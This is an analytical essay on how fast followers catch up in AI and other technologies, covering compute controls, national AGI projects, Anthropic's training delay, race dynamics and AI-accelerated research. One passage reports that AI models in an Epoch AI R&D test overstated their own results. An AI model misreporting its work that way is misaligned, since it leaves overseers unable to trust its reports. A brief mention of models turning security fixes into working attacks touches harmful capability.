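The usual training estimates come from *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which collects three. The highest is from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, though its median across capability levels is only 16 times a year. The estimate includes some models that used unusually large amounts of compute for their ability, and would probably be lower without them. Cheaper chips shorten all these training times further. If better methods halve the cost every eight months and better chips halve it every two years, the combined halving time is six months.

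*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) gives the first estimate for using a model, and the research group Epoch AI gives the second. Epoch AI's range is wide because the rate of decline depends on the task and the level of performance. The fastest declines in that range are recent and may not last.

A follower can avoid the cost of training a model by downloading an open-weight one, whose developer has published its trained parameters. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. The lag depends on the test. According to *How far behind are open models?*, it was four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen.

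In cyber security, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models lagged closed ones by six to seven months in October 2026. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, measured a lag of four to seven months for an open-weight model released in June, down from six to ten months for earlier ones. CAISI, its American counterpart, judged that the same model was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

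These lags are shorter than the halving model predicts. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, took about eleven times as much compute to train as Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released less than six months later with a similar score. If the compute needed halves every eight months, a follower using an eleventh of the compute should have been about 28 months behind. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and the scores may overstate the open model's ability. But followers can also learn from the leaders' published methods and train on the leading models' answers, which the halving model leaves out.

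Each time the leader doubles its budget while a follower's stays the same, the follower waits one halving time longer for the leader's next capability. If performance on a task has a ceiling, as in reading handwritten digits, the leader can't improve much further and everyone else catches up. Where people compete directly, as in financial trading, even a small lead can remain very valuable.

### Controlling a scarce prerequisite

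Governments that want to keep a dangerous capability from spreading can restrict something everyone needs to develop it. The Office of Technology Assessment recommended controlling the steps that are hardest to complete without outside help, since controls on easy steps or widely available equipment achieve little. For nuclear weapons, it found that the greatest obstacle for most countries was obtaining the fissile material.

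In the model, a control that makes the goal c times as difficult for followers delays them by h × log₂(c), where h is the time it takes for the difficulty to halve. A tenfold increase delays them by 33 years if difficulty halves every ten years, but by only 20 months if it halves every six months. The same control therefore delays followers far less in a field that moves as fast as AI.

Followers can also look for a substitute. If the controlled route becomes ten times as expensive but another costs only three times the original price, followers will take the cheaper one. If costs halve every six months, the delay then shrinks to less than ten months. Iraq did something similar when it revived an old method of enriching uranium instead of relying on imported technology that other countries might have embargoed. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Proliferation* (1994) concludes that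 countries seeking such weapons need only old, proven technology.

Kemp infers from the spread of centrifuges that governments should do more to address the reasons states want nuclear weapons, for example by reducing threats to their security. But Iraq's substitute didn't give it a bomb, and he accepts that technology controls can add to the problems of a badly run programme. Controls may therefore still stop a less capable state, even if a more capable one could get around them.

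The most obvious scarce prerequisite for AI is a large supply of advanced chips. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in models trained by the largest investors in compute, so governments could begin by overseeing a few companies and the cloud providers that rent out chips. They think this oversight would address the most severe risks only temporarily, because others can later train similar models with less compute (the access effect). Theft or publication of a model's parameters would end this delay immediately.

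Influencing motives also becomes harder as more people gain access. If 30 states could use a dangerous capability and each had a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 26%. If 10,000 people could use it and each had only a 0.01% chance of doing so, the chance would be 63%.

### Developing protection first

If controls only delay access, people can use the time to prepare. Bostrom uses the term *differential technological development* for speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. This strategy is compatible with his conjecture that people will eventually develop almost every important capability, because it aims to change the order of development.

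Suppose that small groups will be able to afford a dangerous technology in ten years. A defence against it now costs 16 times its budget, but that cost halves every four years, so the defence will be ready in 16 years. If governments quadruple the budget, it will be ready in eight years, two years before they need it. A control that delayed the dangerous technology by seven years would also give them enough time to finish the defence, without extra money.

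The performance effect can help defenders. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the leading developers could use their strongest models to find software weaknesses before people with weaker models exploit them. They also want those developers to test for dangerous capabilities and share the results with governments, so that others have as long as possible to prepare.

Publishing a security fix can show attackers where the flaw is, so even when defenders find a flaw first, users are at risk until they receive the update. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that an open-weight model had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

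The same research can also help both attackers and defenders, so it is hard to speed up only the protective part. In biology, even a better model might not find a treatment for a harmful agent that someone designed with a weaker model. Pilz and colleagues therefore also recommend controls on physical inputs, such as laboratory equipment and made-to-order DNA, which people would still need after the knowledge had spread. Where neither defence nor such controls would work, they think governments may have to restrict the AI capability before it spreads, because a developer can't recall model parameters that other people have already downloaded.

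## What does this imply for concentrating effort on advanced AI?

Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do almost any intellectual work at least as well as human experts. AI that is far better than the experts is called superintelligence. More money would probably bring such AI closer, but companies already spend more on AI than a national project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would. What further effort can achieve depends largely on whether more research can make up for limited computing power, and the evidence on that conflicts.

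### Old ideas and new chips

The main prerequisites for advanced AI are chips, electricity, data and algorithms. Many of the basic algorithms came long before suitable chips. Today's systems are neural networks, programs with many adjustable numbers that are set by training on examples. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized the standard method for training networks with several layers, and by 1989 a team at Bell Laboratories had trained one to read handwritten digits. But neural networks came to dominate image recognition only after 2012, when Hinton and two students trained one on 1.2 million labelled photographs. Training took five or six days on two graphics chips made for video games.

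Those two chips, whose development gamers had paid for, could together do about 3 trillion operations a second. A Cray Y-MP, one of the fastest supercomputers of 1990, peaked at under 3 billion, so the same training would have taken it about 18 years. A sponsor in 1990 could in principle have bought twenty of them, at roughly $20 million each, and finished within a year. But the sponsor would also have needed the photographs, which the public had put on the web by 2012, and some reason to believe that a much larger network would work much better.

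Compute also affects how much a better algorithm helps. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the source of this gain. They tested the important innovations on small models and could explain less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations in the literature added less than another factor of ten.

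They then compared two designs for language models at increasing scale. The older one, the LSTM, processes a text one word at a time, while the Transformer, introduced in 2017, can process all the words at once during training. The Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute. By extrapolating to the largest models of 2023, they could explain a gain of nearly 7,000 times, most of it from the switch to the Transformer. Developers with little compute gained far less from the same algorithms.

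*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of this relationship:

C = min(A, T) × T

where C is the AI's capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the compute used for training. If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 10 × 10, or 100. Making the algorithms ten times better then changes nothing, because there isn't enough compute to use them. Ten times the compute raises capability to 100 × 100, which is a hundredfold increase.

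Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a limit on compute could also substantially slow algorithmic progress. That is plausible, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers another explanation for their result. Developers may have looked for algorithms that work well at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. If compute stopped growing, they might find algorithms that suit a fixed amount.

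The inputs that developers know they need can probably keep growing for some years. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* finds that current trends in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy could continue until 2030, with chips and energy among the likeliest bottlenecks. In that respect, a sponsor of advanced AI is closer to the planners of the atomic bomb in 1942 than to someone who wanted one in 1930. But those planners could use physical theory to work out what a bomb required. AI developers have no comparable theory for determining whether larger versions of today's systems will be enough for AGI or whether a new discovery is also needed.

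### Proposals for a national project

In "The Project", part IV of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that the US government would begin asking around 2026 or 2027 whether it needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. The first official call came sooner, in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its top recommendation a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence capability".

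The government's actions since then have been more modest. In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which the order compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order directed the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI-assisted research. The mission's purpose was to speed up science with AI, not to build AGI, and only Congress could provide new money for it.

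In October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). It has 120 days to report on AI risks, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from excessive regulation (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). The task force may improve coordination, but it has no budget or statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026), so it adds no directed resources of its own.

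Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated that a national crash programme could carry out a training run by late 2027 about 10,000 times as large as the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. That would be about two years ahead of the trend. The compute in the largest training runs has been growing four or five times a year, so the run would be 16 to 25 times as large as the trend implies for that date. A project that started now would have less than half the time they allowed.

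Private spending has also changed the comparison with the Manhattan Project. At its peak, the project took 0.4% of American output, which would be about $125 billion a year today. At the beginning of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft told investors to expect more than $600 billion of combined capital spending that year, mainly on data centres. That total is about five times the Manhattan Project's peak share of the economy, although some of it goes to ordinary cloud computing and some is spent abroad.

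### What a state programme would add

With so much private money already available, a government could contribute more by combining companies' resources than by adding money. If four equally large companies pooled their chips, they could do a training run four times as large as any of them could alone. At recent growth rates, that would save each of them about a year of waiting. But they would lose some of the benefit of pursuing parallel paths.

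A government can also speed up permits for power stations and give a project priority over other customers, as the US government did for vaccine suppliers during Operation Warp Speed. Advanced chips would be harder to get quickly, because one Taiwanese company makes most of them and a new factory takes years to build. At first, spending more would therefore mostly divert chips from other buyers.

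The strongest argument for state involvement is security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that AI companies are open to espionage and sabotage, and that Chinese agents have almost certainly penetrated all the leading American ones. If so, speeding up an American programme would also help China unless the programme's security improved. But government control would not guarantee security, since there were Soviet spies at Los Alamos even though the Manhattan Project was a secret military programme. The government could also require companies to protect their models better without taking over the research. The Manhattan Project is also a poor model because it had a single customer, while AI has more than a billion users.

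### Can more researchers make up for limited compute?

AI research needs people to think of ideas and write programs, and it needs compute to test them. If AI systems can do the work of researchers, a company could soon have far more research labour than it does now. How much this would speed up progress depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Economists often use the formula

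R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here R is research output, K is compute for experiments and L is research labour. The table shows how R changes as L increases from one unit while K stays at one unit.

| Elasticity σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 |

Adding labour can increase a company's output without limit if σ is 1 or more, but only up to a ceiling if σ is below 1.

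*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated σ from the compute, staff and wages of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The baseline model implies that labour can easily replace compute. The second model accounts for the growing amount of compute needed to run an experiment on an AI model as large as the best current ones. If a company's compute grows tenfold but each of these experiments also needs ten times as much, the company can run no more of them than before. The second model's estimate of σ is close to zero, which implies that extra labour alone would achieve almost nothing.

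The choice between the models depends on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. The history of the Transformer suggests that sometimes they can't, since most of its advantage appears only at large scale, and this gives some support to the second model. But researchers can run experiments at several small sizes and extrapolate, as Gundlach and colleagues did. Whitfill and Wu warn that their data on research compute and wages are limited, and the two models give very different answers from the same data, so the question remains open.

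Extra labour also has diminishing returns for other reasons. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model in which researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. If progress rises with the square root of effort, for example, doubling effort increases progress by only 41%.

In the same model, better AI can help by doing more work with each chip or by taking over tasks that only people could do before. If people must still do a tenth of the work on a project, the project can go at most ten times as fast as before, however fast the AI is. AI that could do half of the remaining human work would raise the limit to twenty times. The model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, so it can't show whether they would stop progress first.

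### What AI companies have measured

The most direct evidence that AI speeds up its own development comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models' scores on well-specified tests about twice as fast as in previous years. They attributed most of the speedup to help from AI. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could have helped competitors. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know by how much.

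Epoch AI tested a narrower and harder skill in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked AI models to invent a training method that matched a recent human one they had not seen. It reports that, after thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the gain from the human method and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' reports overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task.

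These findings are compatible, because AI could greatly speed up programming, testing and routine experiments while adding little to the search for new methods. Progress would then double or triple in speed but be limited by how fast people had ideas. Models are improving quickly, however, so the October 2026 results may soon be out of date.

Google DeepMind has made conflicting statements about whether AI is speeding up its progress. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Decrypt reports that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. Decrypt says the company attributed this to more compute and investment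 in its organization. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The October statement is better evidence because it includes measurements, though DeepMind released several new models between the two dates and its position may have changed. Both statements could also be true. If each advance is harder than the last, a company might need more and more help from AI just to keep progressing at the same rate. That help would be a major factor in its gains even though its progress didn't appear to speed up.

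### What a six-week delay achieves

By contrast, on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text and other data. In his statement, reproduced in StanislavKrym's (2026) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei said the company wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

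The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff can keep using its existing models to develop better methods during the delay, then apply those methods when pretraining begins.

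A simplified calculation shows how this works. Suppose that a new model would make research s times as fast, and the company gets it d days late. It loses d × (s − 1) days' worth of work at the old speed, and can make this up at the new speed. The final delay is therefore

d × (1 − 1/s) days

If the new model speeds up research by 5%, a 42-day delay sets research back by two days. If it doubles the speed of research, the same delay sets research back by 21 days. A delay therefore has more effect when AI does more of the research.

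Amodei also proposed a *waiting period* of 60 to 90 days, in which a company could not use a new frontier model to make later models more capable. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Lifland gives the following median estimates, which assume that the longer waiting period starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement in the models:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
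|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

A waiting period achieves more than a single postponement because it applies again to each new model. In the simplified calculation, a 60-day wait delays progress by 30 days for a model that doubles the speed of research, so four such models in a row would add up to a 120-day delay. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate a similar delay to the arrival of superintelligence, and a 37-day delay for a 14-day wait. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result is not independent confirmation. All these estimates assume that AI will soon greatly speed up research, which the evidence from DeepMind and Epoch AI leaves uncertain.

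Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay that long can erase much of a company's lead even if it hardly changes when the world gets dangerous AI. It could also be worthwhile if it prevents someone from stealing the model, regardless of its effect on that date.

Outsiders can't easily check that the delay is real because, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can see when pretraining begins. The company's October share prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the newsletter accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something.

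### The case for racing and the risk of starting a race

Clayton argues that developing AI quickly is a form of protection. "The risk of not being first is high," he said in an interview quoted in The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*. If advanced AI gives its owner a decisive military advantage, a country that slows down alone may be at the mercy of one that doesn't. Amodei accepts part of this argument. He wants to slow development but considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

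A comment on StanislavKrym's post gives a numerical version of the argument for a cautious company. Suppose that things have an 80% chance of going well if this company develops advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone is then a bad choice. The calculation changes if stopping might persuade the rivals to slow down too. If a slowdown by everyone had a 95% chance of going well, the company should stop when the chance that the others will follow is more than

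(80 − 60) / (95 − 60) = 57%

Each company may believe that it is the cautious one. If they all believe this, and each doubts that the others would slow down with it, they all race, even though each would prefer a general slowdown. Zvi Mowshowitz makes a related criticism of Anthropic in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that the company hopes its example will lead competitors to adopt better safety practices, but that its racing towards superintelligence also leads them to race.

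The same could happen between countries. Fear of a German bomb project that barely existed drove the American project, which spurred the Soviet one. An American crash programme for AGI would be hard to hide because it would need enormous data centres, and other governments would infer from it that the United States considered the goal valuable and reachable.

### How much of its lead would a slower country lose?

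ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models are about six or seven months behind American ones, and that they would be 13 or 14 months behind without American methods to copy and American models' answers to train on.

The larger figure comes mainly from a comparison of compute. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that this should give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. By that estimate, American companies would lose about three months of their lead if they gave up half their compute, and about six and a half if they gave up three quarters.

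Chinese companies would also have less to copy if American models improved more slowly or came out later. For these reasons, ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute or AI-assisted research would use up part of the American lead but probably not all, and that delaying releases might preserve the lead. This conclusion depends on China remaining short of chips. The same reasoning weakens the case for racing, because a faster leader gives its followers better models to learn from.

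The AI Futures Project doubts that the United States has a long enough lead to solve the problem alone. It thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress. Lifland therefore recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without falling behind. Amodei, by contrast, thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. They disagree about policy largely because they disagree about how long safety research will take.

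### Moving resources to other work

Governments could also cap the compute that companies use for AI research, a policy Lifland favours. If the cap covered only experiments, its effect would depend on σ, the same elasticity that determines whether extra research labour is useful. Halving the compute for experiments could halve research output if σ were near zero, but if σ were high, AIs doing research could make up for much of the lost compute. A cap on all research compute would be harder to get round, because those AIs need compute to run.

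Fist, Khan and colleagues propose a more selective approach in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. Governments would decide in advance at what point automated AI research becomes seriously risky. If companies passed that point, governments would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to wider use of existing AI. The writers are not certain that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the costs, so they concentrate on preparations that would be useful in either case, such as ways to verify agreements between countries that don't trust each other.

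Wider use of existing AI could be valuable in itself. Semafor's *View* argues that it could support years of innovation and economic growth even if frontier development stopped, provided that people built enough data centres to run it. If so, users would lose less from a delay to the next model than it seems, though they would still miss any benefits that only that model could provide. Other developers will be able to train a given model more cheaply later, so the time gained by delaying is limited unless they face similar rules.

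Redirecting effort requires a clear distinction between research that makes AI more capable and research that makes it safer. Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and Tech Trenches objects that the company decides for itself which work qualifies. Even an honest developer would find this hard to decide, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it a better AI researcher.

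## Would advanced AI shorten the way to other hard technologies?

AI that could do research would make every other goal that depends on research easier to reach. This is the main argument for building advanced AI before attempting fusion power or a cure for cancer. The argument is strongest when the remaining steps toward a goal are mostly thinking, and weaker when they require long experiments, new factories or scarce materials.

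In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good gave an early argument that advanced AI would make other technologies easier to reach. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could do the same again. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. But his argument covers inventing technologies, and people or machines would still have to build them.

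### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, puts numbers on this idea. It measures AI research effort by how many human researchers it would take to do the same work. The argument runs as follows:

1. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year.
2. AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year. Companies have 2.5 times as much computing power for running models each year, and more efficient models do about ten times as much work with each unit of it.
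3. AI will probably match the combined effort of all human researchers within two decades. In the conservative scenario, its effort then grows fivefold a year for another decade. In the aggressive scenario, it grows 25-fold a year.
4. To fit a century of progress into ten years, total research effort has to grow about 600-fold over the decade.

If effort grew fivefold a year for ten years, it would increase by a factor of about ten million. In the paper's model, that would produce more than 300 years' worth of progress at recent rates. The model already includes steep diminishing returns, so about 16,000 times the effort needed for a century of progress produces only about three times as much progress.

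So far the calculation treats research as pure thought. To allow for experiments and equipment, the paper rounds the requirement up to a thousandfold and then multiplies it by ten. The conservative scenario is still a thousand times this higher requirement, and the paper concludes that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

The extra factor of ten is a guess, and it assumes that enough thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments. Whether it can depends on the elasticity of substitution, as with compute in AI research. By the same formula, if the elasticity is 0.5, ten million times as much thinking would less than double the output of a laboratory whose equipment stays the same.

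The paper gives several reasons to expect a looser limit. AI could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and put the equivalent of millions of years of human work into planning the rest. Investors would have a strong incentive to pay for more laboratories. And since overall progress is an average, a century's worth of progress could come from mathematics, computer science and computational biology even if particle physics made none. This last point is fair for progress in general, but it doesn't help someone who wants a particular technology in a slow field.

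### What thinking can't supply

Amodei's own company is trying to build such AI, yet he expects physical limits to matter a great deal. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), lists five things that limit what extra intelligence can achieve:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
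- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so even a far better forecaster could see only slightly further ahead.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and governments slow things down, and AI that respects people would not ignore them.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

He expects AI to get around some of these limits over time, for instance by developing laboratory tests that replace animal experiments. He estimates that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. He is very sceptical that it could bring 100 years of progress in a single year, because experiments and equipment need several rounds of improvement and each round takes time.

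Amodei is optimistic because he thinks that roughly one major discovery a year, often a new tool, drives more than half of the progress in biology, and that better researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes. The delay suggests that the missing prerequisite is sometimes just an idea, but biologists also needed many experiments during those years to find out what CRISPR does, which weakens the evidence.

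Some critics think the emphasis on intelligence is misleading. In the interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Tamay Besiroglu, who had left Epoch AI to launch the company Mechanize, compares talk of an intelligence explosion to calling the industrial revolution a "horsepower explosion". Mechanical power increased enormously, but he thinks many other changes may have mattered as much.

The history of engineering gives this objection some support. The German rocket engineers were highly capable, but they did not learn that vibration was disturbing a relay until many V-2s had failed in flight. In ten of the twelve American radar programmes that Klein studied, most of the spending came after the first full-scale test, although the principles were well known. A cleverer team might have predicted some of the faults in these projects, but to predict all of them it would have needed data on how the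 parts behaved in use, which only testing could supply.

### Estimating difficulty one technology at a time

In July 2026, Epoch AI argued that people had thought hard about how capable AI might become but very little about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. It quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's prediction that a large population of superhuman AIs would probably develop nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Whether that is plausible depends on what those technologies require as well as on how intelligent the AIs are, and almost nobody has tried to work out the requirements.

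Epoch AI proposes a procedure with three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it concretely.
2. State assumptions about the AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what machinery they control.
3. Estimate how long they would need to develop the technology, or what resources it would take.

One possible objection is that economists already make such estimates when they forecast growth. Epoch AI replies that we could not tell from even a hundredfold rise in world output whether anyone could build a given weapon or travel to the stars. Another objection is that the future is too uncertain for such estimates. Epoch AI responds with past successes, such as Tsiolkovsky's rocket calculation and Arthur C. Clarke's proposal for communications satellites, which was about 19 years early. Clarke worked out that three satellites, each fixed above a point on the equator, could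 relay signals to nearly the whole world.

Clarke's case also shows that such studies tend to miss later inventions that make the goal easier. He pictured the satellites as space stations with crews. Transistors and solar cells later allowed engineers to build small, uncrewed ones, so the goal became much easier than his design implied.

A third objection is that nobody can model a mind far better than their own. Epoch AI suggests modelling a weaker one instead. If a billion AIs as good as top human experts could develop nanotechnology in a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. This reasoning can't rule out a technology, because smarter AIs might still succeed where the expert-level ones would fail.

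### From nanotechnology to solar film

Exploratory engineering can show that a machine would work without showing how to make the first one. In his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, Eric Drexler used known physics and chemistry to calculate how bearings, gears and other parts made of precisely placed atoms should behave. The chemist Richard Smalley objected that mechanical "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to place atoms one at a time. Drexler replied that his machines would guide reactive molecules rather than pick up single atoms.

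Living cells already assemble proteins from smaller molecules according to genetic instructions, which is good evidence that some manufacturing of this kind is possible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore presents synthetic biology as one possible route. But an engineered cell is still far from Drexler's general-purpose factory. Getting from one to the other would require intermediate technologies that nobody has fully specified, so the difficulty is hard to estimate even if the final design is sound.

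The philosopher Stuart Armstrong and the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg studied a still more ambitious goal: sending self-copying probes to every reachable galaxy. As Epoch AI describes it, they combined a probe design from the 1980s with a procedure for dismantling planets for materials. They concluded that humanity could launch the project within decades. Physics may well allow this, but the plan relies on machines that can turn raw rock into copies of themselves, and building those machines is the hardest part.

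Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the funder Coefficient Giving, has made a more detailed study of a more modest system. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, he asks how quickly solar power could reproduce itself if robots and computers did all the work. His main assumptions are:

- Panels last one year instead of 25, so they can be thin plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre and unrolls across the ground.
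- The film contains two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal that manufacturers do not yet use in such panels on a large scale.
- Batteries made mostly of iron ore store power for the night, and aluminium lines carry it 1,000 km.
- Factories stand close together, so materials spend almost no time in transit.

This system would take 10.4 days to generate the energy needed to make another like it, compared with about a year for the panels in today's solar farms. If it used all its energy to copy itself, its capacity could grow by at most 1/10.4 a day, so it would double about once a week at the fastest.

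The factories need energy too, and fast growth makes them more expensive. If capacity grows at a rate λ per day, the average factory has been running for only 1/λ days and has had little time to repay the energy that went into building it. Binder estimates that this adds 154λ days to the payback time. The growth rate is one divided by the total payback time, so

λ × (10.4 + 154λ) = 1

The solution is λ = 0.054 per day. Adding the time it takes to process materials and build the factories slows growth a little more:

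| What the calculation includes | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| Energy for panels, cables and batteries | 7 days |
| Energy for the factories as well | 13 days |
| Processing and construction time as well | 16 days |

Other versions of the system give between 9 and 23 days. These figures are limits on growth in energy supply, and Binder acknowledges that robots and computer chips, which have long supply chains, may limit the economy's growth more. With present production methods and full automation, even free energy would raise the economy's maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because steel and machine tools would then become the bottleneck. The doubling time would fall from about seven months to five and a half.

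Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates a slower pace for the economy as a whole. He finds that a fully automated economy using American production methods from 2017 could double its physical output roughly every year. But the first doubling from today's economy would take several years, because there are few robots and few machine tools for making more. Electricity generation would take about four years to double. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* also predicts that physical growth will start later and proceed more slowly than the growth in AI's abilities, with AI at first directing human workers.

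The note introducing Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), comments that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That assessment is reasonable, because Binder rules out the objection that energy must keep growth slow but assumes from the start that AI can do all human work, including controlling robots.

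### Mathematics

Mathematics has few physical prerequisites, so better thinking should help there soonest. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that AI had helped solve hundreds of long-standing problems since September. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude.

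The work took about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check each logical step, and independent groups confirmed it the next day. A week earlier, forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035, according to a comment by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky quoted in TheZvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

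An earlier result helps explain why progress came so quickly. In October, OpenAI's AI had proved a weaker form of the hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said this proof used many ideas that people had already toyed with but never put together. The components existed, and the hard part was searching through their combinations. AI can do this very fast when a computer can check each attempt.

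Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* warns that this ability may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming. Yudkowsky expects the methods to work for anything people can definitely test. If he is right, progress elsewhere will depend heavily on how long a test takes. Computers can check a proof within a day, but doctors may need years to find out whether a drug works.

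### Drug development

AI has already shortened the early stages of drug development. Ya Libnan's *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026) reports savings at Novo Nordisk and Sanofi. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* gives figures for 22 drug candidates from Insilico, a company that designs drugs with AI. Technology Networks' *AI Is Accelerating Drug Discovery, but Patients Will Prove Its True Value* has the broadest estimate, which Jean-Philippe Vert, who runs an AI biology company, relayed from drug companies.

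| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Designing, making and testing new molecules (Novo Nordisk) | About 8 rounds of 8 weeks | 3 rounds of 4 weeks |
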